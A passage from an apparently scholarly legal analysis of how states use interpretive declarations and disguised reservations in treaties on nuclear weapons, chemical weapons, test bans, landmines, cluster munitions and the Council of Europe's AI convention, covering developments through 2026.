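Non-aligned states have focused on the wartime exception. In the late 1990s Egypt asked the parties to confirm that Articles I and II allowed no exceptions and applied in war as well as in peace. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, has repeatedly called on the nuclear powers not to share nuclear weapons for military purposes under any security arrangement.

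Russia first made its accusation at an NPT meeting in 2014 and repeated it at the April 2015 review conference. It argued that NATO violated both articles by training soldiers from non-nuclear states to use nuclear weapons and including those states in nuclear planning. This argument is weaker than Egypt's because training and planning transfer neither a weapon nor control over one, and Soviet negotiators had agreed to drop the words that would have covered training.

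In March 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, a non-nuclear party to the treaty since 1993, and said the United States had been doing the same for decades. In May 2026 Russian and Belarusian forces practised using nuclear weapons, including mock deliveries of warheads, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026). Russia is now also breaking the treaty if training allied soldiers broke it in 2015.

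NATO governments face a similar constraint. They can call Russia's deployment in Belarus dangerous, but can hardly argue that stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's soil in itself violates Article I. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reports that in October 2024 Germany, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands told a UN General Assembly committee that NATO's arrangements were fully compatible with the NPT. Russian practice now supports that position for peacetime, though it does not establish what the treaty's other parties accept or what happens once a war begins.

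A review conference could in principle settle the question, because the parties try to adopt its conclusions by consensus. The conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference president, Do Hung Viet, also mentioned difficulties with other parts of the text but called the sentence on Iran "a very important reason" for the failure. The parties therefore still have no agreed answer on whether the ban on transfers applies in wartime.

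### If the United States had deposited its answers

If the United States had attached the four answers to its ratification on 5 March 1970 and called them an understanding, the first two would be interpretive declarations under the Guide's test, because they explain what "transfer" and "control" cover. The first part of the third would also be one, and the fourth probably would be too, since it relies on the ordinary idea that a new state can succeed to the position of an old one. The sentence about going to war would be a disguised reservation, because it would stop Article I from applying in circumstances that the article does not exclude.

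The NPT does not ban reservations, so critics would have had to show that this one was incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. They would have had a good case, because an exception that lets a nuclear power arm its allies whenever they decide to go to war defeats much of the purpose of a ban on transfers.

Depositing the text would also have forced other governments to take notice. Governments did respond to other statements lodged with this treaty. Cameroon objected in 1969 to a British declaration that excluded Southern Rhodesia for the time being, and Britain and the United States both answered Italy's paragraph on peaceful explosions. The Soviet Union would have found it harder to stay silent about a formal American statement on sharing nuclear weapons with West Germany, and Rusk wanted to avoid the risk that a public protest could lose the treaty West German and Italian support.

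The United States would also have benefited, because its reading of the peacetime rules would have been in the treaty's official record from the start, along with any replies, and later interpreters could have taken both into account.

An American understanding would not have protected the allies that host American nuclear weapons, because Article II binds those allies and one state cannot make a reservation on another's behalf. Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany would each have needed to claim the wartime exception when they ratified in 1975. Italy's remark about "existing security commitments" is too vague to count as such a claim.

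## Declarations to weapons treaties that forbid reservations

The treaties banning chemical weapons, nuclear tests, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions all forbid reservations to their articles, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments have still filed dozens of statements about how they interpret these treaties.

### The four clauses

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since April 1997. Its Article XXII, reproduced in the US Department of State's *Article XXII Reservations*, begins, "The Articles of this Convention shall not be subject to reservations." It bars reservations to the annexes only if they are "incompatible with" the Convention's "object and purpose".

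The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not yet in force. Article XV, as reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bars all reservations to "the Articles of and the Annexes to this Treaty". It allows reservations to the separate Protocol and the Protocol's annexes only if they are not "incompatible with the object and purpose of this Treaty".

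Article 19 is identical in the Mine Ban Convention of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008: "The Articles of this Convention shall not be subject to reservations." Neither convention has annexes, so the ban on reservations covers every obligation.

The differences follow from where the drafters put the technical detail. The annexes to the Chemical Weapons Convention contain lists of chemicals and long rules on inspections. In the test-ban treaty, the inspection rules are in the Protocol, and the annexes only list states. Under both treaties, a government that dislikes an inspection detail can therefore make an open reservation, provided it leaves the treaty's purpose intact, and has less reason to disguise one. The American condition that no chemical sample may leave the country for analysis concerns an annex, but it is doubtful whether even the more lenient rule for annexes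 permits it.

### Statements on chemical weapons

*Verdrag tot verbod van de ontwikkeling, de produktie, de aanleg van voorraden*, the Dutch-language page on the convention in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank), lists 24 parties with statements. Several of the statements concern the Falkland Islands, Gibraltar or whether Palestine is a state, and have little to do with chemical weapons.

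Many other declarations are statements of policy. China called on countries that had abandoned chemical weapons abroad to destroy them, which Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires. It also warned against abuse of challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice on another's territory. When it signed in 1993, China demanded that all export controls inconsistent with the convention be abolished. It dropped that demand when it ratified in 1997, but Pakistan kept it.

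In a more forceful statement, Pakistan declared that abuse of the inspection rules "will not be acceptable" and that it would never allow its sovereignty and security to be compromised. If Pakistan meant that it could turn away inspectors whenever it judged a request abusive, the statement was a reservation, because the convention gives that judgement to its Executive Council. The Council can stop an abusive inspection by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. But Pakistan did not claim a right to turn inspectors away, and the Guide presumes that statements about treaties that forbid reservations are not reservations.

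Iran "reserves the right to withdraw" if other parties treat it unequally, disclose its confidential information or impose restrictions that the convention does not allow. The convention already lets a party withdraw, but only if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Iran may simply have been listing events that it thought would meet this test, which would make its declaration a policy statement rather than a reservation. But it did not mention supreme interests, and a right to withdraw over a single disclosure of confidential information would go beyond what the convention allows. The declaration's status is therefore doubtful, but this has little practical importance because each state judges its own supreme interests.

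Cuba declared that it took no responsibility for the American naval base at Guantánamo, because it could not know whether the United States kept chemical weapons there. This is a fair reading of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose duties mostly concern places under a party's jurisdiction or control. Cuba also claimed the right to require inspectors bound for the base to enter through Cuban territory. This requirement would burden the inspectors and the United States without reducing Cuba's own obligations, so it looks more like a proposal than a reservation.

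When Syria joined in 2013, it affirmed that it would enter into no relations with Israel under the convention. This appears to exclude the treaty's effect between the two states, but the Guide treats statements of non-recognition as neither reservations nor interpretive declarations. In any case, Israel has signed the convention but not ratified it.

The most awkward statements come from thirteen members of the European Community, which declared that they would implement the convention "in accordance with" their obligations under the Community treaties, to the extent that those rules applied. Five of the thirteen (Denmark, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) objected in 2003 when Uruguay promised to apply the Rome Statute in accordance with its constitution. The European statements are easier to excuse, because trade in chemicals was partly a Community matter and the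 governments were probably explaining which institutions would carry out which duties. Still, the governments did not say what would happen if a Community rule conflicted with the convention, and Uruguay could have objected to their statements on the same grounds.

### Statements on the test ban

Article I of the test-ban treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists statements by eight states, including Israel's reply to Iran.

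Germany's statement is a clarification. Germany understands that nothing in the treaty may prevent research into controlled thermonuclear fusion, which engineers hope to use in power stations. A reactor that fuses hydrogen steadily does not explode. In another method, lasers crush a pellet of fuel that then burns very briefly, and a literal reader might call that a tiny nuclear explosion. The word "controlled" addresses this objection reasonably well, because people would not use it to describe a bomb.

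Colombia and Guatemala declared that they would owe no money under the treaty until it entered into force. This is also a clarification, and it is correct because the commission preparing the monitoring system was set up by a separate 1996 resolution.

The Holy See and China mainly made statements of policy. China asked the other nuclear powers to give up nuclear deterrence and bring home the weapons they had stationed abroad. It also wrote that its supreme national interests "demand that it ensure the safety, reliability and effectiveness of its nuclear weapons" until all such weapons are gone. A government that thought only a test could establish reliability might cite this statement to justify one, and the statement would then be a reservation to the treaty's central article. But China did not claim a right to test, and laboratories can check weapons by other means. The phrase "supreme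 national interests" also resembles the wording of Article IX, which lets a party withdraw on six months' notice, so China was more likely hinting at withdrawal than at an exemption.

Iran's statement is the most mixed. Its second paragraph concerns "national technical means", the satellites and sensors that a state operates itself and whose data it may use to request an inspection. Iran argued that these should not include espionage or information from human sources, and China took a similar view. This part of the reading is sound, because human sources are not technical means. Iran also wanted states to phase out these national systems as the treaty's own monitoring network developed. The French version in the United Nations' *Traité d'interdiction complète des essais nucléaires* adds to the English one that states should be able to use national means only temporarily, and only for explosions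 that the network does not cover. The treaty contains no such limit. If Iran refused an inspection on this ground, it would be reducing its own obligations, but the word "should" makes the statement read more like a proposal to change the treaty.

In the third paragraph of its declaration, Iran expressed its "strong reservation" about Israel's inclusion in the treaty's Middle East and South Asia group, which fills seven of the 51 seats on the Executive Council. Lebanon used similar words in 2005. Annex 1 lists the groups, and Article XV forbids reservations to that annex. Israel replied in January 1997 that the Iranian declaration was incompatible with the treaty, and urged other signatories to reject "the Iranian reservation".

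Israel took the word "reservation" from Iran, but it is misleading here because in ordinary diplomatic English it can mean only a misgiving. Iran and Lebanon predicted that quarrels within the group would make the Council hard to form, and wanted the parties to find a solution. Neither declared that the grouping would not apply to it. These political protests show that a statement called a reservation may be milder than its name suggests. If Iran later refused to take part in choosing the group's members because Israel was among them, the refusal could breach the treaty, whatever Iran wrote in 1996.

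Iran and China have signed but not ratified. If any part of their statements is a reservation, they would normally have to confirm it when ratifying, so other governments will have another chance to ask what the statements mean. Lebanon ratified in 2008, and the database does not show that it confirmed its text then.

### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The negotiators deliberately left "nuclear explosion" undefined in the treaty. In a nuclear weapon, ordinary explosives squeeze plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction grows by itself. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use explosives on the same material but keep it below that point, so the reaction dies out. A hydronuclear experiment falls between a subcritical experiment and a full test. The chain reaction begins to grow but stops after releasing perhaps as much energy as a few pounds of TNT, which may be less than the ordinary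 explosives release.

The treaty's wording alone does not make it obvious whether a hydronuclear experiment is a nuclear explosion. During the negotiations, the nuclear powers considered thresholds from a few pounds of TNT to a hundred tons or more. In August 1995 the United States proposed a zero-yield standard, which forbids any experiment with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. By the American account, the other four recognized nuclear powers accepted it before the treaty opened for signature. None of the five attached this reading to its signature, so the UN's record of statements does not contain it.

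Suppose a nuclear power ratified the treaty with an understanding that "nuclear explosion" means a nuclear release above one hundred tons of TNT. This would be a disguised reservation, because a ninety-ton blast is an explosion in any normal use of the word. A four-pound threshold is harder to classify. The text allows that reading, but the negotiating record counts heavily against it because the powers discussed such thresholds and gave them up, so it is probably best called a wrong interpretation. If the state acted on it, other governments might never find out, because no distant seismic station can reliably detect a release that small.

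An understanding could also make the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty stricter. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but a later Senate might consent on the understanding that the ban is zero-yield. This would not be a disguised reservation, because it would not reduce American obligations, but it would not bind Russia or China either. If the Senate made American consent depend on Russia and China accepting the zero-yield standard, the understanding would become a conditional interpretive declaration. Article XV might then forbid it, even though its only aim was to hold every party to the strictest reading.

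In 1996 Iran complained that the treaty "bans explosions" and so leaves other ways of developing weapons "wide open". Iran, a critic of the nuclear powers, thus conceded that experiments without a nuclear explosion remain lawful.

The missing definition became a public problem in 2025. On 30 October President Donald Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the tests would involve "noncritical" explosions, which the zero-yield standard allows. Vladimir Putin then asked Russian officials for proposals on possible preparations for testing. In February 2026 an American official told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a test with a nuclear yield in June 2020, which China denied.

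Testing "on an equal basis" could therefore mean very different things. If Russia or China conducts hydronuclear experiments and believes the treaty permits them, an American president could order the same and claim only to be matching them. If the treaty sets a zero-yield standard, all three states would be acting against it. The treaty does not yet bind any of them as parties, although a state that has signed it must not defeat its object and purpose before deciding whether to ratify.

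Nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force have not ratified it or no longer count as having done so. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned at the end of August 2026 that any resumption of testing could set off reciprocal tests. Until the treaty enters into force, its Executive Council cannot ask a state to explain a suspicious experiment, and its parties cannot meet to agree on what counts as an explosion.

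### Joint operations and the ban on mines

The Mine Ban Convention is the clearest example of several governments using understandings to protect the same interest. Under Article 1, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines, or to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids (Ireland, Department of Foreign Affairs, 2000).

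The United States has not joined the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, and its allies expected to fight beside it. A British officer in a joint headquarters might help to plan an offensive in which American engineers laid mines. The convention forbids parties to assist in banned activities and requires them to punish violations under their criminal law, so the meaning of "assist" could decide whether that officer had committed a crime.

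Seven states have lodged understandings about joint operations with states outside the convention that use mines. Verdragenbank's *Verdrag inzake het verbod van het gebruik, de aanleg van voorraden* reproduces them in English. Canada made the first on 3 December 1997, the day the convention opened for signature. It declared that "mere participation" in such operations would not, "by itself", be assistance, encouragement or inducement. Canada limited this to operations that the UN had sanctioned or that otherwise complied with international law.

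Britain followed in July 1998, adding "planning" to the activities covered and dropping the Canadian condition about lawful operations. The Czech Republic in 1999 and Poland in 2012 used almost the same words as Britain. Serbia and Montenegro declared in 2003 that mere participation "does not in any way imply" assistance, and Montenegro repeated this in 2006 after becoming independent.

The Canadian and British understandings are best classified as interpretive declarations. A soldier does not help to lay mines just by serving in the same coalition as an army that lays them, and the words "mere" and "by itself" allow for a different answer when the soldier does more. An officer who marks the minefield on the map has assisted on any ordinary reading, and the British statement does not clearly contradict this. Britain later described fairly strict limits to the other parties: its forces would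 not plan for the use of mines, train others to use them, or provide security or transport for them.

The Serbian wording is less careful because it omits "by itself". This brings it closer to a general exemption for planning, although "mere" still limits it.

Australia's declaration of January 1999 is much longer and much harder to defend. It would limit "assist" to "actual and direct physical participation" in an activity the convention forbids, and exclude "permissible indirect support", such as providing security for another state's personnel while they engage in that activity.

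Under this reading, Australian soldiers could guard American engineers while they laid a minefield. Guarding people so that they can finish a job is a common way of assisting them, and the convention forbids assistance "in any way". The reading also makes the ban on assistance nearly redundant, because someone who directly and physically takes part in laying mines is already using them, which another paragraph forbids. Calling the support "permissible" assumes the point in dispute. This part of the declaration goes beyond any reasonable reading of the text, so it is a disguised reservation.

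Australia also understood that "anti-personnel mines" did not include munitions that a soldier sets off by command. This is correct, because the convention defines these mines as ones set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact. Australia understood "use" to mean physically placing mines, not receiving an "indirect or incidental benefit" from mines that others had laid. This can be argued for a unit that happens to camp behind an old minefield, but less easily for one that chooses its position because of the minefield.

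Australia also read the phrase "jurisdiction or control" as excluding the temporary occupation of foreign territory. A party must clear mines from areas under its jurisdiction or control. An occupying army controls territory, at least temporarily, and the drafters used "or" so that control would be enough without legal title. The convention gives a party ten years for clearance and allows extensions, which answers the objection Australia could raise that nobody expects troops to clear a whole province during a six-month deployment. This part of the declaration also appears to remove a duty.

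The Australian government had a domestic reason to spell all this out. The *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Act 1998*, which implements the convention in national law, received assent on 21 December 1998, less than four weeks before Australia ratified. Soldiers who would now face prosecution for breaches had a fair claim to know what "assist" meant, but that does not justify such a narrow definition.

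### Who objected

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines criticized the statements on joint operations and pressed governments to reject any help with mine-laying. Some parties read the article more strictly than Canada and Britain did. Brazil, for example, took it to forbid joint operations in which an ally might use mines. The parties discussed this at their meetings over several years but did not adopt a common reading.

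No state is known to have formally treated any of the seven statements as a reservation. Verdragenbank lists no objections to them, but this is weak evidence, because it also lists none to Ukraine's later suspension of the convention, to which several states certainly objected.

Governments had reasons to stay silent. Most of the states that cared about joint operations were allies of the United States, and a government that called Australia's statement a reservation would have invited questions about its own forces. Others may have stayed silent to keep important military powers in the treaty. Canada, Britain and Australia had already filed their statements when Raul Goco told the International Law Commission in June 1999 that a state might join the mine ban and then interpret it in its own way.

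A forbidden reservation does not become valid because other states fail to object, so Australia would still be in breach if its soldiers guarded a mine-laying team. But no court has compulsory jurisdiction over the question, and an Australian soldier deciding what to do would probably consult Australian instructions first.

### How the cluster munitions treaty answered the question

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small explosives, some of which fail to go off and later kill civilians. Governments negotiated the convention against them in 2007 and 2008, when they already knew about the dispute over the mine treaty. Like that treaty, the convention forbids a party to assist anyone in a prohibited activity, although the drafters left out the words "in any way". American allies, including several that had lodged understandings about the mine treaty, made clear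 that they wanted the text itself to protect joint operations.

Article 21(3) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions provides that, "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", parties and their personnel may engage in military cooperation and operations with states outside the convention that might use cluster munitions. Under Article 21(4), a party still may not itself develop, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use these weapons, or "expressly request" their use where it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions.

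In return, the article requires each party to tell governments outside the convention about its obligations, promote the convention's norms and "make its best efforts to discourage" the use of cluster munitions. None of the seven understandings on mines contained comparable duties. If an American officer proposes a cluster strike to a British colleague, Britain, if not the British officer personally, therefore has a treaty duty to argue against it.

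Article 21 did not end the disagreement. Campaigners read it as confirming only that taking part in a joint operation is lawful, and hold that the ban on assistance otherwise still applies. Some governments emphasize the word "notwithstanding" and conclude that their forces may give help that Article 1 would normally forbid, unless the fourth paragraph lists it. Their reading has some support, because the list includes using and transferring the weapons but not guarding or refuelling the aircraft that carry them. The campaigners can answer that a duty to discourage the use of a weapon is hard to reconcile with a right to help someone use it.

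Writing the exception into the treaty was still a better way to handle the problem. It applies to every party, so no state gets its own version of the treaty. Governments that disliked the exception could bargain for limits before they joined, and they obtained some. A party that now declared that merely taking part in joint operations is lawful would only be repeating Article 21. A statement allowing its pilots to drop American cluster bombs would contradict the article's fourth paragraph so plainly that nobody would mistake it for an interpretation. The drawback is that critics can no longer call the exception void, since it is part of the treaty.

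### Ukraine's suspension and the European withdrawals

On 18 July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it had "decided, as of July 17, 2025, to suspend the operation" of the Mine Ban Convention. The one-sentence communication appears in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (2025). Russia, which never joined the convention, had laid mines across much of Ukraine, and Ukraine did not want to fight under a restriction that did not bind its enemy.

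In 2016, after Russia seized Crimea and parts of the east, Ukraine informed the UN in a declaration that its application of the Mine Ban Convention in territory outside its control was "limited" and "not guaranteed". A second note in 2018 applied those words only to Article 5, the duty to clear mined areas, and only in occupied territory. The 2018 note is close to a statement of fact, since Ukraine could not send clearance teams behind Russian lines. The 2016 note was too broad because it covered the whole convention, including the ban on laying mines, which Ukraine could obey anywhere. Neither note would have allowed Ukraine to lay mines on its own side of the front.

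Ukraine could not simply leave the convention either. Under Article 20, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, or, if the state is in an armed conflict at that point, when the conflict ends. The convention does not mention suspension. Ukraine's national law relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental change of circumstances, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). The note to the UN cited the Vienna Convention only in general terms.

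The legal case for the suspension is weak but not absurd. Human Rights Watch's *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law from Challenges to Mine* (2025) maintains that Article 62 does not apply during armed conflict. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, was more open to the argument in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He thought Ukraine might have joined on the implied condition that it would not be at a disadvantage against an enemy willing to use mines. But he noted that no international tribunal had accepted a claim of fundamental change since the Vienna Convention entered into force. The words "never under any circumstances" also weaken the case for suspension, since a ban on using a weapon is obviously meant to apply in wartime.

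Kolb's decisive point is that the suspension could not take effect by Ukraine's decision alone, even if Ukraine had a good claim under Article 62, because the Vienna Convention requires a state to notify the other parties and give them a chance to respond. He also considered whether a state's right to withdraw includes the lesser step of suspending. If it does, the limits on withdrawal should also apply to suspension, and Ukraine would have to wait until the end of the war.

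By the end of November 2025, Austria, Belgium, Norway and Switzerland had sent the UN objections to Ukraine's announcement, and France had sent a related communication. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* also lists New Zealand and Colombia among the objecting states. Switzerland condemned Russia's invasion and its use of mines, but said Ukraine's announcement "has no legal effect". In December the parties met in Geneva and, after difficult negotiations, adopted a final report stating that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They called on Ukraine to stay engaged as a party.

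This was a stronger response than any of the understandings on "assist" had received. Objecting was easy because Ukraine had not claimed that the convention permitted what it wanted to do. The parties only had to decide whether a party may suspend the treaty, without classifying Ukraine's statement or agreeing on the meaning of a word. Many of them also sympathized with Ukraine, and by objecting they could defend the rule without disputing Ukraine's account of the war.

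Five of Russia's neighbours withdrew from the mine ban treaty. According to Verdragenbank, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Because they were at peace, their withdrawals took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. Other governments and humanitarian groups regretted these decisions but had no legal ground to call them invalid. Lebanon, however, joined the mine ban treaty in May 2026.

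An understanding would not have been enough for Poland. It ratified in 2012 with the British wording on joint operations, which protected Polish soldiers serving beside Americans. When Poland later wanted the option of mining its own border, it needed to escape the ban on use, and no definition of "assist" could help with that. Every other party would have recognized a declaration that "use" did not cover minefields for national defence as a forbidden reservation, and a late one. Withdrawal did some damage to Poland's reputation, but it gave the country a clear legal right to make and lay mines.

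Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty just as openly, so it did not need to argue for a narrower definition of a nuclear explosion. Its parliament voted for the withdrawal in October 2023, on the ground that the United States had never ratified the treaty, and legislators said Russia's test sites were ready if the Americans tested.

States have therefore withdrawn openly, instead of using disguised reservations, only when they wanted to do what the treaty bans. Australia wanted only to keep working with an ally that might lay mines, not to lay them itself. Leaving the treaty would have been a large sacrifice for that purpose, while the understanding Australia lodged in 1999 has had almost no drawbacks for it.

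## Declarations under the Council of Europe's AI convention

Australia had to put its reading of "assist" into a declaration because the mine treaty contained no exception for joint operations. The first treaty on artificial intelligence also forbids reservations, apart from one for federal states. But governments have much less to gain from disguising a reservation as a declaration, because the treaty already lets them choose how to address private companies and contains exclusions for national security and defence.

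### What the convention requires

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. A committee drafted it at ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, took part, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

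The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must cover matters such as transparency, discrimination and privacy. If a welfare office relies on an AI system to refuse someone a benefit, that person should be able to complain to an authority and learn enough to contest the decision. Governments must also assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether to ban some uses, although each decides for itself which uses are unacceptable.

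These duties are loose. The word "maintain" means that existing law may be enough, and under the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), guidance and other non-binding measures are acceptable too. When a duty has many reasonable readings, few declarations about it will clearly fall outside them and count as reservations.

### Who has joined

Twenty states and the European Union had signed the convention by late October 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record of the treaty. The signatories include the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) records that Parliament had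 consented in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Even if four suitable states ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027. No EU country has signed separately, so the missing ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. Switzerland is unlikely to be among the first, since the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial intelligence* gives spring 2027 as the date for the public consultation on the Swiss implementing law.

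### The one permitted reservation

Article 33 allows a federal state to reserve the right to assume the convention's obligations consistently with its constitutional division of powers. The convention must still apply to the central government. Where a matter belongs to the constituent states, the central government must recommend the relevant provisions to them and encourage them to act. If the United States ratified with this reservation, the convention would cover its federal immigration service. If a state police force used AI to identify suspects, the federal government might only have to make a favourable recommendation to that state.

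Although the treaty authorizes it, this is a true reservation under the Guide to Practice, because without it the convention would bind the whole country. A state must make it when signing or ratifying. No state has done so yet, but Canada, Switzerland and the United States could still make it when they ratify. Article 34 provides that "[n]o other reservation may be made in respect of this Convention."

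Unlike the Law of the Sea Convention, which covers interpretive declarations in Article 310, the AI convention has no general clause on them, but governments may still make them. A Conference of the Parties, made up of all the parties, has the task of examining the effects of any reservation and of "any declaration made under this Convention". Those words may cover only the declarations that the convention itself provides for, but the Conference can also make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the text. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose, so no court can classify a declaration without the declaring state's agreement.

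### The choice about private companies

Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, Article 3 imposes a more general duty to "address risks and impacts" in line with the convention's object and purpose. When signing or ratifying, each party must declare whether it will do this by applying the main duties, in Chapters II to VI, to those actors or by taking "other appropriate measures".

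The declaration is a choice that the treaty offers, and guideline 1.5.3 treats such choices as neither reservations nor interpretive declarations. A party that opts for other measures does not escape any duty it already had, because the convention imposes its main duties concerning companies only on parties that choose them. The party also does not explain what any of the treaty's terms mean.

A party that takes the second option still has a binding duty, but may need to do very little to meet it. According to the explanatory report, the duty "does not necessarily require additional legislation", and voluntary measures can count. Such measures might include voluntary commitments by individual industries, codes of ethics and standards. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting at which officials and their advisers discussed these as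 ways to implement the convention. Switzerland also plans legislation and has not yet declared which option it will take.

A government could misuse the declaration to do more than choose between the two options. If it declared that it would take no measures on private companies, it would exclude the duty that applies under either option. It would do the same on a smaller scale if it listed among its "private actors" a firm that runs a city's benefits system under contract, because that firm acts on behalf of a public authority. Both statements would be forbidden reservations, even if the government cited Article 3.

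Parties may amend their declarations at any time. The drafters expected governments that start with other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves, but Article 3 does not prevent a party from scaling back its commitment. Under Guideline 2.3.3, a state could not reduce its obligations through a later statement of this kind. However, the Guide is not binding, and the convention's express permission to amend should prevail over it. A new government could therefore undo its predecessor's full commitment by letter. Article 3 sets no waiting period for such an amendment, whereas leaving the convention takes at least three months.

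### National security and defence

Article 3 also excludes two subjects that governments often try to protect with an understanding. "Matters relating to national defence" are outside the convention altogether. A party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", provided that these comply with international law and respect the country's democratic institutions.

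If the AI convention had covered all public authorities, a state that declared it understood this term to exclude its army and intelligence services would have made a disguised reservation, like the state that exempted its army's barrels in the invented chemical treaty. The negotiators put the exclusions in the text, so the exclusions are valid and available to every party. The convention on cluster munitions dealt with joint operations the same way.

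Under the explanatory report, the security exclusion is fairly narrow. The convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers systems with both security and civilian uses when an authority uses them for civilian purposes. But other governments will find it hard to check where a party draws the line. Parties must report what they have done about public authorities and private actors under Article 3(1), but they do not have to declare what they treat as national security. If a government stretched the term to cover the surveillance of peaceful protesters, other governments might never find out, whereas a disguised reservation would at least give them a text to object to.

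The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, tried to tighten both exclusions in April 2024. Its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) proposed letting parties restrict the convention only for activities "necessary to protect" their security or defence, and deleting the separate defence exclusion. The governments adopted neither change.

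### The declarations so far

Overheid.nl lists statements by Norway, Ukraine and the European Union, five in all, and no objections to any of them.

Norway made the simplest declaration. When it signed in September 2024, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. The declaration uses the treaty's wording for the first option and adds to the obligations Norway would otherwise have.

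Ukraine took the second option when it signed on 15 May 2025. It promised "other appropriate measures" consistent with the convention's object and purpose, but did not name any. Its statement does not reduce any of its obligations, so it is not a reservation. It is less clear whether the statement complies with Article 3, which requires a party to specify how it will meet its duty. Naming one of the two options arguably satisfies the wording, but other governments learn almost nothing from it about what Ukraine will do. Once Ukraine is a party, it will have two years to report the details.

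In a second statement, Ukraine declared that the convention would not apply to territory under Russian occupation until it regained full control there. Of the five, this comes closest to a reservation in effect, because a treaty normally binds a state throughout its territory, and the Guide classifies a statement excluding part of that territory as a reservation. However, Article 32 allows a state to specify the territory to which the convention will apply. The explanatory report adds that a party needs a valid reason to leave out part of its own territory, such as a different legal system there. Lack of control is at least as good a reason, since Ukraine cannot supervise the AI systems that the occupying authorities use. The statement should not excuse what Ukraine does elsewhere. For example, a ministry in Kyiv that used AI to decide on the pensions of people living under occupation would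 be acting in territory the convention covers.

The EU's declaration on private actors is the hardest to classify. The EU states that it will apply Chapters II to VI to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union "through the implementation of" its Artificial Intelligence Act, the main EU law on AI. It adds that other EU law may also contribute.

The EU's declaration is narrower than Norway's promise. The convention covers AI systems from design to retirement, but the EU's list starts when a system reaches the market. A European firm that designed a discriminatory hiring system and sold it only abroad would seem to fall outside the declaration. The declaration is still not a reservation, because the EU could have chosen other measures for all private companies and so can presumably choose them for some. The EU must still address the risks from whatever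 its declaration leaves out.

The reference to the AI Act raises the problem that eight governments saw in Uruguay's declaration to the Rome Statute. But Uruguay made its constitution a limit on what it would do, whereas the EU promises to apply the convention's duties and names the law it will use. The reference is most naturally read as describing how the EU will implement the convention, not as limiting its duties, and the Guide's presumption for treaties that forbid reservations supports that reading. The EU would be turning its declaration into a disguised reservation if it later argued that a company's conduct could never put the EU in breach of the convention as long as the company complied with the Act. Weakening the Act would not change the EU's duties under the convention.

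The EU's other declaration applies the convention to the territories where the EU treaties apply, within the limits of the Union's powers. Article 32 expressly allows the EU to specify where the convention applies, so this is not a reservation either.

Article 27 of the AI convention provides that EU members apply EU rules in their dealings with each other. The EU therefore also had no need to repeat the statements that thirteen European governments attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which they promised to implement it in accordance with Community law. Unlike those statements, Article 27 protects the other parties, since EU rules may not prejudice the AI convention's object and purpose or its full application to countries outside the Union.

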